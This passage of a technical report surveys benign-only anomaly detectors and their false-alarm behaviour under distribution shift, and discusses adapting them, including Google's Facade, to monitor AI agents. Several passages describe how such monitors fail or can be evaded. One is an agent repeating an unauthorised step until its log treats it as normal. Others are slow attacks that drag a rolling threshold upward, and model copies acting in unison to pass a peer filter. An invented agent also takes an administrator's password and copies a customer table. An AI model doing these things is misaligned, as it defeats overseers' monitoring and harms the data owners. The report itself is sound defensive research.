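The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four hosts. On Trace it caught 82 per cent of the attack processes, while the learned detectors caught almost none. All the detectors, including the allowlist, performed poorly on Cadets and FiveDirections.

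The learned detectors had false-positive rates of 0.08 per cent or less, in most cases because they hardly ever raised an alert. On FiveDirections, all four had an F1 of 0.000. A false-positive rate that stays low from one day to the next is of little use if the threshold is so high that attacks also score below it.

Theia was a partial exception. Guerra and colleagues' own detector, Theseus, uses a graph network followed by an autoencoder. On Theia, it had a precision of 61 per cent, compared with the allowlist's 18 per cent, and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Lowering its threshold to 0.6 times the original value raised its F1 to 0.62 and its false-positive rate to only 0.03 per cent. The researchers found this threshold by looking at the test results, so an operator with only benign data would not have known to choose it. Theia's records are also more complete than those of the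 other hosts, with 87 per cent of the descriptive fields filled in, compared with 24 to 53 per cent.

These results suggest that much of what the learned detectors could find in this data was novelty, in that attackers ran programs the computer had not run before. That makes benign shift a serious problem, because a software update or a new assignment also brings new programs. An allowlist flags those programs too, and a learned detector that relies on novelty probably will as well.

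The allowlist produced far more false positives when Guerra and colleagues listed exact command lines, which include the options and file names given to a program, instead of program names and paths. On Trace, recall rose from 82 to 98 per cent, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.03 to 28 per cent and the number of flagged processes from 700 to 690,666. On Theia, the false-positive rate rose from 0.24 to 9.2 per cent, while recall rose by only three points. Command lines often contain values that are new every time, so a method that flags any new text will flag a lot of routine work, even over a few days.

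### Counting the alarms that a detector raised

Reported precision can also hide false alarms on the original data, before any shift. ThreaTrace's reported precision was 0.938, but only seven of the 994 alarms it raised were on its own attack list. When Moon and colleagues reproduced the figure, the detector's scoring rule counted 12,847 correct detections and 843 false alarms. Together these are nearly 14 times the number of alarms, because the rule can count many labelled neighbours of a single alarm as correct detections.

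Flash, another provenance detector that uses this rule, raised 19,774 alarms on the same host and had a reported precision of 0.928. Only 20 of those alarms were on the shorter attack list from another detector's evaluation. Moon and colleagues do not say which list is right, but an operator would have 19,774 alarms to review either way. The shorter list may omit nodes that an analyst would want to see, and the longer one may include harmless neighbours of the attack.

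Retraining a detector on the same data can change its results as much as a distribution shift can. Moon and colleagues retrained ThreaTrace five times. The published model had raised 994 alarms, and the new versions raised between 2,724 and 9,698. On the shorter attack list, the false-positive rate was 0.28 per cent for the published model and roughly 0.8 to 2.7 per cent for the new versions. The team also trained 40 versions of Velox, a simpler detector, after correcting one flaw in its code. On the host CADETS, four versions raised more than 1,000 alarms each, and the other 36 averaged fewer than four.

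Researchers who train one model before a shift and another after it could therefore mistake this variation for an effect of the shift. It is safer to keep one trained model fixed and compare its alerts on old and new benign data, then repeat the comparison with several trained models. The calibration set also needs to stay the same size, because a smaller sample was enough to multiply false alarms in Moon and colleagues' test on CADETS.

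### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Some published host results don't measure how an old threshold performs on new data, because researchers set the threshold using the new data. Moon and colleagues read the released code of nine detectors and found that four used the attack labels in the test data to choose what to report.

MAGIC is a detector that learns by rebuilding hidden parts of the graph. Its paper describes a threshold based on the benign false-positive rate, but the released code uses the labelled test results to pick the threshold that reaches a chosen recall, 99.76 per cent for CADETS. ThreaTrace's code trains and discards models until one has a recall above 80 per cent and a precision above 70 per cent on the test data. Orthrus and Velox save several versions of the model during training, and their code reports the one with the best test score.

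MAGIC's threshold depends on how high the test attacks score. If every score had doubled between the training and test periods, the threshold would have doubled too, and the false-positive rate would have stayed the same. That rate is what an operator would get after recalibrating with a full set of labelled attacks from the new period, which nobody has in practice. Tests of this kind can reveal that a detector has become worse at ranking attacks above benign activity, because no threshold can fix that, but they can't reveal that scores have shifted enough to make an old threshold unsuitable.

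Moon and colleagues measured the effect of one of these practices, choosing among a detector's saved models by test score. They compared it with taking the last saved model, using 160 trained versions of Orthrus and Velox. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how many separate attacks they found and how precise their alerts were. Taking the last model lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the detector and host. On Theia, Velox fell from 0.755 to 0.423. The better detector on each host was the same under both methods, so choosing by test score distorts claims about how well a detector works more than claims about which one is better.

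Orthrus also uses unlabeled test data. It divides its highest test scores into two groups and raises alerts on the upper one. This lets the threshold follow a shift, and an operator could do the same with a day's logs. However, the method always finds an upper group, so it raises alerts even on days without an attack. Guerra and colleagues switched off the grouping for this reason and used the highest benign validation score as the threshold instead.

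### Harmless events that nobody has labelled

Bilot and colleagues point out that public recordings seldom label rare but harmless events, such as updates or bursts of heavy but authorised use. When a detector flags one of these events, the test therefore counts a false alarm without showing its cause, even if the threshold was chosen correctly.

The missing labels matter because different causes of false alarms need different remedies. Suppose a detector's false-positive rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent in the second week of a recording. If the extra alarms all come from one software update, they may stop when the update is complete, or an operator could suppress them using a list of planned maintenance. If they come from a lasting change in the computer's workload, the detector needs new benign training data. An analyst cannot tell these cases apart from a recording without notes on updates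 and workloads, or from a single false-positive rate for the whole week.

Bilot and colleagues therefore want future recordings to label benign anomalies, or at least note when maintenance and workload changes took place. Guerra and colleagues propose a matching test. Developers would train detectors and set thresholds on several documented kinds of harmless work, then test them on one period of familiar work and one of unfamiliar work, each containing both harmless activity and attacks. The difference in false-positive rate between the two periods would directly measure the effect of the shift. The attacks in the second period would show whether a new threshold could correct for the shift while still detecting attacks.

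## A benign-only detector that aged well: Google's Facade

Since 2018, Google has used a benign-only detector called Facade to find insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access or whose accounts an outsider has taken over. It is the strongest published evidence that such detectors don't always lose accuracy quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues tested it on a simulated attack and found that models whose training data ended a year earlier ranked the most suspicious attack events about as well as up-to-date models did. Facade may have aged better than the autoencoders in the cloud and network tests because it scores how well an access fits the person who made it, instead of reconstructing events.

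### Comparing a person with a resource

An event in Facade is one person opening one resource, such as a document, a database table or an internal web page. Two neural networks, called towers, process the person and the resource separately.

The context tower takes as input a person's job category, length of employment and weighted lists of colleagues. Colleagues get more weight if they often share small meetings with the person or have recently reviewed the person's code. The lists also include people who share the person's manager or cost centre.

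The action tower receives the resource's access history, a list of the people who have opened it before, weighted by how often each did so. It gets no information about a file's contents or whether the person read, edited or shared it.

Each tower turns its input into a unit vector with no negative entries. The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, or one minus their dot product. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. A sales analyst should get a low score for opening a spreadsheet used mainly by the sales team and a high score for opening a chip design used only by hardware engineers.

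### Training on artificial mismatches

Kantchelian and colleagues train the towers without attack data by pairing the person from one real event with the resource from another. For example, they might pair the sales analyst with the chip design. Training lowers the scores of real pairs and raises the scores of these artificial ones.

Some artificial pairs are harmless, as when two members of the same team swap files. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that these errors stop mattering given enough data and a flexible enough model. The ideal model gives the highest scores to the events with the lowest lift, where

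lift = P(resource | person's context) / P(resource)

Suppose a design file accounts for one in 100,000 of all accesses in the company. Its lift is 200 for engineers on that product if it accounts for one in 500 of their accesses, and 0.01 for sales staff if it accounts for one in 10 million of theirs. An obscure file that accounts for one in 10 million of all accesses, but one in 50,000 of its own team's, also has a lift of 200 for that team. Rarity alone therefore does not make an access suspicious, whereas Kairos gives every new file the maximum rarity value. Some benign shifts also leave lift unchanged. If everyone starts to open a file ten times as often, for example, both probabilities rise tenfold.

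The method fails if the inputs to the two towers reveal which pairs are real. If both inputs contained the user's name, the model could check whether the names matched, and every real access, harmful or not, would score zero. Matching timestamps can cause the same problem. To catch such shortcuts, the researchers tune the model on later events involving people or resources held out of training.

### Filtering events and grouping them by person

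Google's logs contain about 10 billion events a year even after duplicates are removed, so a very accurate model still makes many mistakes. Facade therefore drops a high-scoring event if other people with similar coworkers opened similar resources at about the same time. In the tests, one other person was enough. Such overlap usually has a business reason, such as a new project whose members all start opening its files. The filter removes false alarms from this common kind of benign shift.

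Its effect varied by resource type. It cut the false-positive rate at which the first attack events appeared by a factor of more than 20 for web requests and almost two for database tables, but made no noticeable difference for documents.

Facade also leaves out resources that more than 2,000 people open in a day. It excludes the first access to any resource too, because there is no history to compare it with. This prevents false alarms when somebody first opens a new file, but it also means Facade cannot detect an attack from that access.

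The next step combines each person's remaining events from the past seven days. Facade groups similar actions into clusters, takes the highest score in each cluster and adds up those scores. Someone who makes 300 requests to one unfamiliar site, each scoring 0.6, gets a total of 0.6, whereas adding every request's score would have given 180. Someone who opens three unrelated resources scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 2.4. The researchers required that extra activity never lower a person's total, because an average would have let an attacker hide unusual actions among routine ones.

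### How many attackers it found

For the test, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. They chose their own methods and targeted a media platform, a hardware product, AI research and security research. Investigators later identified 980 of the roughly 100 million events in that period as part of the attacks.

| Share of events audited | Approximate number of events | Attack events among them |
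|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | 300 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 4, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | Nearly 10% of those aimed at the hardware product, and some aimed at two other targets |

Many of the other attack events were ordinary actions, such as looking someone up in the company directory. Kantchelian and colleagues consider continuous auditing of single events too expensive, so they also ranked people. Each day, analysts would audit the ten highest-ranked people not audited in the past week. This method found three to four of the fifteen attackers, a recall of 20 to 27 per cent. Simpler ways of combining scores needed far more audits to do as well.

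Ten audits a day among more than 100,000 employees is a false-positive rate of at most 0.01 per cent. But over two weeks that makes 140 audits, and about 97 per cent of them would have been of people outside the exercise. The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise an attacker whenever they audit one. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice, because an analyst from another team often cannot tell what a person's work requires.

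Facade's low false-positive rate therefore comes with low recall. The researchers chose this trade-off, reasoning that one detected event can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. This is reasonable for a last line of defence, but Facade would have missed most of the attackers.

### The ageing test

The main model's training data covered one year and ended 90 days before the attack. For the ageing test, Kantchelian and colleagues trained other models on data that ended 0, 180 or 365 days before the attack, training each version five times. At false-positive rates below 1 in 10,000, where Facade operates, all the versions performed alike. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, models trained on more recent data tended to do slightly better. During the longest gap, Google reorganised teams, moved people between jobs, and started and cancelled projects.

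This is good evidence that Facade's ranking of events did not get worse, but it does not show that a threshold set a year earlier would still have worked, because the researchers never fixed one. They ranked all the events from the attack period and counted how many attacks fell within the top 1 in 10,000, or some other share. The false-positive rate in such a test is the share that the analysts audit, so the test could not reveal a loss of calibration.

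An operator who audits the ten highest-ranked people each day needs no fixed threshold, and the number of alerts cannot rise. Any harm from a distribution shift then lowers recall, which is much harder to notice than extra alerts.

The comparison also uses few attack events. The main model ranked only four of them in the top 1 in 100,000, all aimed at one product. Training each version five times shows how much the results vary with the random start of training, but not how much they would vary with a different attack. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate loss of recall.

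### Attacks hidden in the training data

Kantchelian and colleagues also tested what happens when the supposedly benign training data contain errors or attacks. They first labelled some random mismatches as real events. Facade could still find attack events in the top 1 in 100,000 when the mislabelled mismatches made up less than 1 per cent of the events labelled real, but its performance fell as their share grew.

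Then they copied the simulated attack itself into the training data and labelled it normal. With up to four copies of each attack event, Facade still ranked some of the attack in the top 1 in 100,000, and with up to 16 copies, it ranked some in the top 1 in 10,000. At 256 copies or more, its ranking was worse than random.

The 256 copies come to about 251,000 events, or 0.0025 per cent of the roughly 10 billion in the training data. Facade thus tolerated far more random error than repeated attack. Random errors are spread over many unrelated pairs of people and resources, but 256 copies of one event train the model to treat that person's access to that resource as normal. An AI agent that takes the same unauthorised step in hundreds of sessions could contaminate its own log in the same way.

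### Why it may have aged well

Kantchelian and colleagues attribute Facade's longevity to its inputs. The weights of the two towers stay fixed after training, but the system keeps updating its descriptions of people and resources. When an analyst moves from sales to hardware, Facade's daily refresh adds the new colleagues to the analyst's context. The model should then give lower scores when the analyst opens hardware files. A document created after training, unlike a new tool under one-hot encoding, needs no input position of its own, because Facade describes it by the people who have opened it.

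What the model learned about individual usernames can still go out of date, but usernames change more slowly than files do. If new employees account for 15 per cent of a file's weighted history after a year, the other 85 per cent still consists of usernames that were in the training data.

This explanation is plausible, but the ageing test does not isolate it, because every version used fresh inputs. The very large training set, the tuning on unfamiliar people and resources, or the removal of first accesses may also have helped. Researchers could separate these causes by freezing the descriptions for a year along with the weights, or by training an autoencoder on the same inputs and ageing it in the same way.

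Fresh inputs also have a drawback. Once an attacker has opened a file, the attacker's name becomes part of its history, so a second visit may look more normal than the first. Kantchelian and colleagues also point out that Facade cannot catch employees who misuse files from their own work, because such access fits its context.

### What could replace coworkers for an AI agent

Kantchelian and colleagues designed Facade for human users, whom it describes mainly by the people they work with. Those features do not carry over directly to an AI agent, which has no manager and attends no meetings. Facade's way of describing resources should transfer more easily, because a log can show which people have used a table before, directly or through an agent. But Facade needs a stable identifier for each resource. It worked better for documents and tables than for web requests, and its developers have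 not solved how to handle one-off commands, which make up much of a coding agent's log.

An agent's task is the closest equivalent to a person's job. Advani's Trajectory Guard has one tower for the task and another for the sequence of steps. It is trained on mismatched pairs of tasks and sequences as well as on reconstruction. On a balanced validation set with artificial anomalies, its F1 was 0.82 with mismatched pairs alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both. Matching actions to tasks seems useful for agents too, but Advani did not test how the model's performance changes over time.

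Trajectory Guard uses a triplet loss, which compares a matching and a mismatched sequence for the same task. Facade's developers, Kantchelian and colleagues, rejected this kind of loss because each task may end up with its own score scale, and a single threshold would then be too strict for some tasks and too lax for others.

Random mismatches can also be too easy to detect. *Skynet* (2026), a benign-only detector for agent workflows, avoids altering workflows at random because a model can trivially tell the results from real ones. Pairing a banking task with a session that controls a music player has a similar weakness, since training on that pair does little to help the model detect a banking session that reads one more customer record than it should.

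The task must also be specific enough to rule out some actions. According to Datadog's *Profiling coding agents via tool calls*, which covers 656 runs of Claude models, a baseline of clean runs gave no false alarms on well-defined tasks, but the signal was unreliable on vague ones. The agent that sent the false homicide tip had instructions to invent its own example tasks, so almost any action on a webpage would have fitted them. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) tested earlier checks in which a language model reads both the task and the proposed action. On agents that operate a computer, about half the actions these checks flagged were false alarms.

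A detector could instead compare each access with the user who requested the work. That user has coworkers, so Facade's existing features would apply almost unchanged. The log would have to connect every action to both the agent and the user, and many logs do not. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary of a March 2026 talk by Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce, describes engineering logs that recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it. After fixing this, Salesforce built baselines for each user, agent and customer organisation, and it now gets fewer than 30 alerts a day from about 1.8 million prompts. The summary does not report recall, so it is unclear how much abuse the system misses.

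The log has to record who gave the agent its task, as well as which account the agent used. In the invented session at the start of this report, a person asked the agent to fix a sales report, and the agent took an administrator's password and copied the customer table. A detector that looked up only the login would compare the query with the administrator's normal work and might find nothing odd.

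Some agents run on a schedule rather than at a user's request. An operator could assign each one to a responsible employee, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that companies often create automated accounts outside the procedures they use for staff and never review the accounts' permissions. A user's normal work is also an imperfect guide to what an agent should access, since the agent may legitimately enter systems that the user never opens.

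The remaining option is to compare an agent with others of the same kind. *ProvAgent* (2026) does something similar with provenance graphs, comparing suspicious items with harmless ones that have the same label. A language model makes the comparison, with instructions that a difference alone does not prove an anomaly.

Someone has to decide which agents count as peers. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes grouping agents that share a purpose, role, software framework or deployment. A recognised authority would sign each agent's membership, because an agent could otherwise claim to belong to a group with looser norms. The log would also contain signed records of every software change and of every agent that another agent starts, so an analyst could tell a planned update from an unexplained change in behaviour. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic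 AI* (2025) would tie each agent's baseline to a verified identity and a declared scope, which could help with agents that have no history. Neither proposal shows that its groups or identities would keep false-positive rates stable.

Peer comparison would handle some benign shifts well. If a model update makes every agent in a group run three extra queries, no agent stands out. But Facade's filter is safe only if compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, and that is not true of copies of the same model. If 50 copies read the same malicious webpage and all open the payroll table that afternoon, the filter would treat this as shared business activity and remove all 50 events.

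## Recalibration, retraining and second-stage review

Most benign-only detectors, unlike Google's Facade, use a fixed threshold, so their operators have to correct them after a distribution shift. The corrections range from a statistical test that takes minutes to a second review of every alert.

### Testing whether scores have shifted

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a framework that checks a detector's scores for benign shift and then helps retrain the detector. OWAD needs no examples of attacks.

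OWAD first replaces each score with its approximate rank among the old benign scores, so a score higher than 80 per cent of them becomes 0.8. It then sorts the old and new ranks into two histograms with the same bins and computes the KL divergence between them:

*D* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of new and old scores in a bin, and the sum runs over all the bins. The divergence is zero if the histograms match. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, OWAD uses a permutation test. It repeatedly pools the old and new scores, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the divergence. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which the divergence is at least as large as the observed one.

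Ranks work better than raw scores for detecting shift, because raw scores tend to fall into a few bins. When Han and colleagues compared Kyoto traffic from 2011 and 2012, the test on raw reconstruction errors gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to indicate a shift. With ranks, the p-value was 0.00 between the two years and 0.49 between two samples from the same year.

OWAD was also tested on the control system of a Chinese power grid, where DeepLog monitored each device's logs for 18 weeks. Analysts checked the alerts on three representative devices.

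| Device | False alarms, week 1 | False alarms, week 9 | p-value, week 9 | False alarms, week 18 | p-value, week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 0.999 | 79 | 0.257 |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 0.000 | 1,678 | 0.000 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 0.000 | 3,103 | 0.000 |

The test was clearly right about devices B and C. Device B's logs changed gradually as the number of users and their file transfers changed. Device C had a system update around week 9, after which its services started in a different order.

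Device A is harder to explain, because its false alarms rose more than fivefold but the test detected no shift. Han and colleagues do not give weekly log volumes, so the device may have produced more logs. A histogram test can also miss a real rise in the false-positive rate, because nearly all of the histogram lies below the threshold.

Suppose the false-positive rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and an operator compares the scores of 1,000 old and 1,000 new benign sessions using ten bins that each held 10 per cent of the old scores. If nothing else has changed, the top bin now holds 10.9 per cent, which gives a divergence of about 0.0004. With samples of this size, chance alone produces about 0.009. Counting alerts would work much better, since the operator would expect one alert in the new sessions at the old rate and see about ten.

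Testing too often for a rise in the alert rate causes false warnings. The open-source library agentnorm, which monitors AI agents, includes a test that stays valid however often the operator uses it. In its developer's simulations, the true alert rate stayed at 1 per cent for 10,000 runs. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error level, repeated after every run, wrongly reported a rise in 35 per cent of the simulations, compared with 3 per cent for the library's test. However, the library's test is slow to detect a real rise. When the alert rate doubled to 2 per cent after 1,000 normal runs, the test's median warning came 1,460 runs later.

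Mousavipour and colleagues adapted OWAD's permutation test to a supervised detector. Their autoencoder learns from labelled normal traffic and attacks, and measures how similar each new connection is to the average normal one. They fit one Gaussian to the similarity scores of normal traffic and another to those of attacks, then use Bayes' theorem to turn each score into a probability that the connection is normal. The permutation test compares the old and new histograms of these probabilities. After a shift, the detector labels the new traffic itself and retrains on a selection of it, so no analyst has to label it.

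This raised F1 by up to 11.72 per cent over OWAD on three network datasets. However, the result is weak evidence about false positives. In the newest dataset, about 98 per cent of the normal connections were synthetic, because the original recording contained very few. A detector that labels its own training data may also make the most mistakes on traffic that has changed.

### Moving the threshold

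A new threshold is enough to restore calibration. The simplest automatic method is a rolling quantile. For a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the operator might set the threshold at the tenth-highest of the latest 10,000 session scores and update it after every session.

The rolling threshold adapts quickly when scores rise. Suppose a software update lifts all benign scores above all the old ones. A fixed threshold would raise an alert on each of the next 10,000 sessions, while the rolling threshold would do so on each of the first ten. From then on, after *k* new sessions, the rolling threshold is the tenth-highest of the *k* new scores, so the next session exceeds it with probability 10/(*k* + 1). The false-positive rate is about 10 per cent after 100 sessions and 1 per cent after 1,000. Over all 10,000 sessions, the rolling threshold would raise about 79 false alarms on average.

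When scores fall, the threshold adjusts slowly, because the ten highest old scores keep it high until they leave the window. If attacks also score lower, the detector could miss them for thousands of sessions.

A more serious weakness is that, unless someone checks that the sessions in the window are benign, a rolling quantile fixes the overall alert rate at about 0.1 per cent, whatever the sessions contain. If 1 per cent of sessions are harmful, the detector can then catch at most about a tenth of them. An agent that repeats the same unauthorised step, with the same high score each time, would raise ten alerts and then no more while those sessions stay in the window.

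A slow attack is even harder to notice. If 1 per cent of sessions belong to an attack whose scores rise gradually over several weeks, the threshold rises with them and the number of alerts stays close to ten per 10,000 sessions. An operator who watched only that number would see nothing unusual, though an analyst who read the alerts could still discover the attack. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies a detector that keeps moving its centre towards recent data. It proves that an attacker with a limited share of the traffic can move the centre only so far if the operator stops the updates whenever false positives on held-out benign data exceed a set limit.

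#### Weighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal methods deal with a change in the mix of familiar work. Each calibration session gets a weight *w*, the ratio of how common sessions like it are now to how common they were during calibration. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives a general formula, which for a single calibration set becomes

*p* = (*w*_new + total weight of calibration sessions scoring at least as high) / (*w*_new + total weight of all calibration sessions)

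Suppose an agent's calibration set has 900 report repairs and 100 data exports, and the agent now does equal numbers of each. Each repair gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each export gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. A new export scores higher than every repair and all but four of the exports. Its unweighted p-value is 5/1,001, or 0.5 per cent, so a detector with a 1 per cent limit would raise an alert. Weighting raises the p-value to (5 + 20)/(5 + 1,000), or 2.5 per cent, so the detector would not raise an alert.

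Reweighting old sessions requires correct weights and calibration data that include every kind of work the agent now does. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* explains that the method handles changes in mix where old and new data overlap, but not arbitrary changes between distributions that don't overlap. If the agent has a new tool, no old sessions use it, so there are none to give more weight.

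Large weights also make the calibration set less informative. In the example, the 1,000 sessions carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. *Beyond Validity* (2026) recommends using effective sample size only as a diagnostic. In the example, an operator could not tell from it that the lowest p-value an export can get is 5/1,005, or 0.5 per cent. A detector with a limit of 0.1 per cent could therefore never flag an export. *Almost Controlled* (2026) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which an operator might use to limit the share of alerts that are false, can exceed its limit when it uses weighted p-values from a finite sample.

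#### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the shift at all. They adjust the alert level after each outcome:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

The rule was designed for prediction intervals, but it also works for alerts. The target false-positive rate is α, the current alert level is α*ₜ*, and γ is the step size. For a benign session, err*ₜ* is 1 if the session raised an alert and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, each false alarm makes the detector stricter about raising alerts, and each benign session without an alert makes it slightly less strict.

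Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error approaches α over time, however the data change. Their argument also implies that the number of false alarms over *T* benign sessions can exceed α*T* by at most α₁/γ + 1, where α₁ is the starting level. If α and α₁ are both 0.1 per cent and γ is 0.0001, the excess is never more than 11 false alarms, even if the agent's work changes suddenly and completely.

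The rule can achieve this by switching the detector off. When α*ₜ* falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and the detector raises no alerts. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 with a target of 10 per cent to predict the volatility of share prices, and kept the error rate close to the target even through the 2008 financial crisis. With the same step size and a target of 0.1 per cent, one false alarm would move α*ₜ* from 0.001 to about −0.004, and the detector would then raise no alerts for about 800 sessions. A smaller step avoids this after a single false alarm, but a run of 11 would still stop all alerts. As with ordinary conformal p-values, the guarantee does not cover recall.

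The rule also depends on knowing which alerts were false. In forecasting, the true value is soon known, but in monitoring someone has to review each alert. If the operator saves time by counting every alert as false, the method tracks the alert rate and can adapt to a slow attack, as a rolling quantile can.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) modifies the rule so that it no longer requires knowing the size of the shift, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) is designed to make it respond sooner. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) instead learns how much weight to give each past score.

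### Retraining the model

When ranking is lost, the model or its inputs must change. Retraining can also help when only calibration is lost, and it greatly reduced false alarms on the power grid. Han and colleagues updated the models for devices B and C in week 9 and tested them again in week 18. Device B then had 154 false alarms instead of 1,678, and device C had 98 instead of 3,103. They had no confirmed attacks to test on, so the effect on recall is unknown.

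OWAD reduces the work of confirming that new training data are benign. It searches for a small set of new items that, together with old items that still look normal, reproduces the new score histogram. Analysts label only these items and remove any attacks. For one grid device, they labelled about 200 log entries in half an hour. For the Kyoto traffic, Han and colleagues judged 5,000 labelled connections a year to be enough.

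A detector retrained only on new data may flag old kinds of work that are still legitimate. If an agent prepares quarterly accounts in March and June, a detector retrained only on April's sessions could flag the June work. OWAD therefore adds a penalty to the training loss for changing the model's parameters. The penalty is largest for parameters that matter most to old items that are still typical, and small for parameters that matter only to outdated items.

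Han and colleagues tested OWAD on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer. They updated DeepLog once, with labels for at most 30 per cent of the new sample, and then tested it on later periods. In the third period, false alarms fell from 6,585 without an update to 2,519 with OWAD, and missed anomalies fell from 39 to 35. Ordinary retraining on old and new logs, with the same number of labels, gave 6,213 false alarms. The F1 score in the third period was about 0.65 when they updated DeepLog in the first period, but below 0.45 when they waited until the second.

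Even the better result left thousands of false alarms. In the CAShift cloud tests, retraining a detector on a small sample sometimes made it worse.

#### Learning continuously

*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) updates a host detector as it runs, without labels from analysts. It divides the provenance record into 15-minute windows and predicts the type of every event in each window. It treats an event as anomalous if its prediction error is more than two standard deviations above the window's mean error. Because this threshold is calculated from the window, a change that raised every error by the same amount would not create more anomalies.

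To decide whether an anomalous event should raise an alert, METANOIA also uses a suspicion level between 0 and 1 for each process, file and network socket. Sockets start at 1 because Ying and colleagues assume that attacks come from outside, and everything else starts at 0. Suspicion spreads when a process reads from a suspicious source, writes a file or starts another process, and it weakens by 5 per cent at each step. METANOIA treats anomalous processes with low suspicion as new but harmless and adds them to a memory pool. It links later events to this pool so that the model does not forget the stored processes.

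METANOIA further investigates highly suspicious anomalous processes by tracing paths through the events around them. It raises an alert when a path is long and irregular and contains many different items. After each window that contains new but harmless activity, it trains the model on the new data.

Ying and colleagues compared METANOIA with Kairos on six recordings from DARPA exercises. These are averages per recording, which had 691 windows on average.

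| Detector | Windows with false alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning without the safeguards | about 340 | 2% | 100% |
| Kairos | 7.3 | 33% | 66% |
| METANOIA | 6.7 | 43% | 95% |

With continuous learning alone, about half of all windows raised a false alarm, probably because a threshold based on each window's own average will mark something as unusual in almost every window. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the suspicion levels, the memory pool and the path check. METANOIA improved on Kairos more clearly in recall than in false positives. Its false-positive rate was about 1 per cent of windows, only slightly lower than Kairos's, and it raised more false alarms than Kairos on two of the six recordings.

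Kairos was fragile in another way, because its rarity check depends on a few benign reference days. When Ying and colleagues dropped one of the three reference days for a host, the number of windows with false alarms rose from 1 to 95. METANOIA has no fixed reference period, but Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it still raises false alarms just after a computer's work changes.

Continuous learning also risks contamination. On five of the recordings, no attack process or file entered the memory pool. On the sixth, 12 did, because the log did not record process creation and suspicion could not spread properly. This check covered only the pool, but the description of the update suggests that the model trains on everything in a window, so it could learn from an attack that happened alongside harmless new work.

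The suspicion rule would need changes for AI agents, because an agent that exchanges data with a remote language model at every step would always look suspicious. Ying and colleagues name long-running processes with frequent outside contact as a typical source of false alarms. If the rule ignored exchanges with the model, it could miss an agent that decides to use an administrator's password when no outside attacker is involved.

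### Starting a new baseline for a known change

When a company installs new software or changes an agent's model, prompt or tools, it can start a separate baseline for the new version to avoid the many alerts the old baseline would produce.

agentnorm does this for every version of every agent. Its developer had fitted a set of five checks to one group of agents and then applied them to an agent they had never seen. Every one of its benign runs raised an alert. The check for unfamiliar tools flagged all the runs, since every tool was new for that agent, and the check on the number of calls flagged 54 per cent. The checks on data volume, order of steps and access to other customers' data raised no false alarms.

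The developer then gave the checks different rules for a new version. Some checks, such as the one on the amount of data returned, use the history of other agents. The check on access to other customers' data needs no history, because the operator can state in advance which customer a run may serve. The check on the number of calls stays off until the version has enough runs of its own, since a normal number for one agent may be far too high for another. With these rules, none of the benign runs triggered an alert.

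Monitoring has a large gap while the history builds up. In tests on synthetic runs with a 1 per cent false-positive limit, agentnorm caught 99 per cent of runs with three extra calls and all runs that repeated a call ten times in a row. But agentnorm caught none of 1,000 such runs when the version was new.

Recalibrating for a new agent version can take longer than the version lasts. If a 1 per cent false-positive limit is split equally among five checks, each gets 0.2 per cent, which requires at least 500 calibration runs. An agent with 50 runs a day needs ten days to produce them. According to agentnorm's documentation, agent versions change weekly, so this agent would never be fully calibrated. An operator could shorten the wait by running the new version on old tasks before release, or have people read more of its sessions in the first days. Without such a review, any misconduct that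 arrives with the new version becomes part of its baseline.

A provider can also change a hosted model without renaming it. agentnorm can detect this by sending the model the same test prompts at intervals and comparing the style of the answers. With 20 prompts, the test always distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro. With five, it could never detect a change, because its lowest possible p-value was 1/16. The test also almost never detected when the same model received different retrieved documents, a change that could well alter an agent's actions.

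These figures come from the developer's own documentation. The attacks were artificial, and the real traffic consisted of tens of runs from one deployment.

### Passing alerts to a second reviewer

An operator can also leave the detector's false-positive rate high and have a language model or an analyst review its alerts. Suppose the detector flags 1 per cent of benign actions and the reviewer wrongly confirms 2 per cent of those. The combined false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02 per cent. For the fleet with a million actions a day, false alerts fall from 10,000 to 200.

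The recall rates of the two stages also multiply. If the detector catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and the reviewer confirms 90 per cent of those, the combined recall is 81 per cent. Of 20 harmful actions a day, the detector misses two, which the reviewer cannot recover, and the reviewer confirms about 16 of the other 18. Precision rises from 0.2 per cent after the detector to 7.5 per cent after review.

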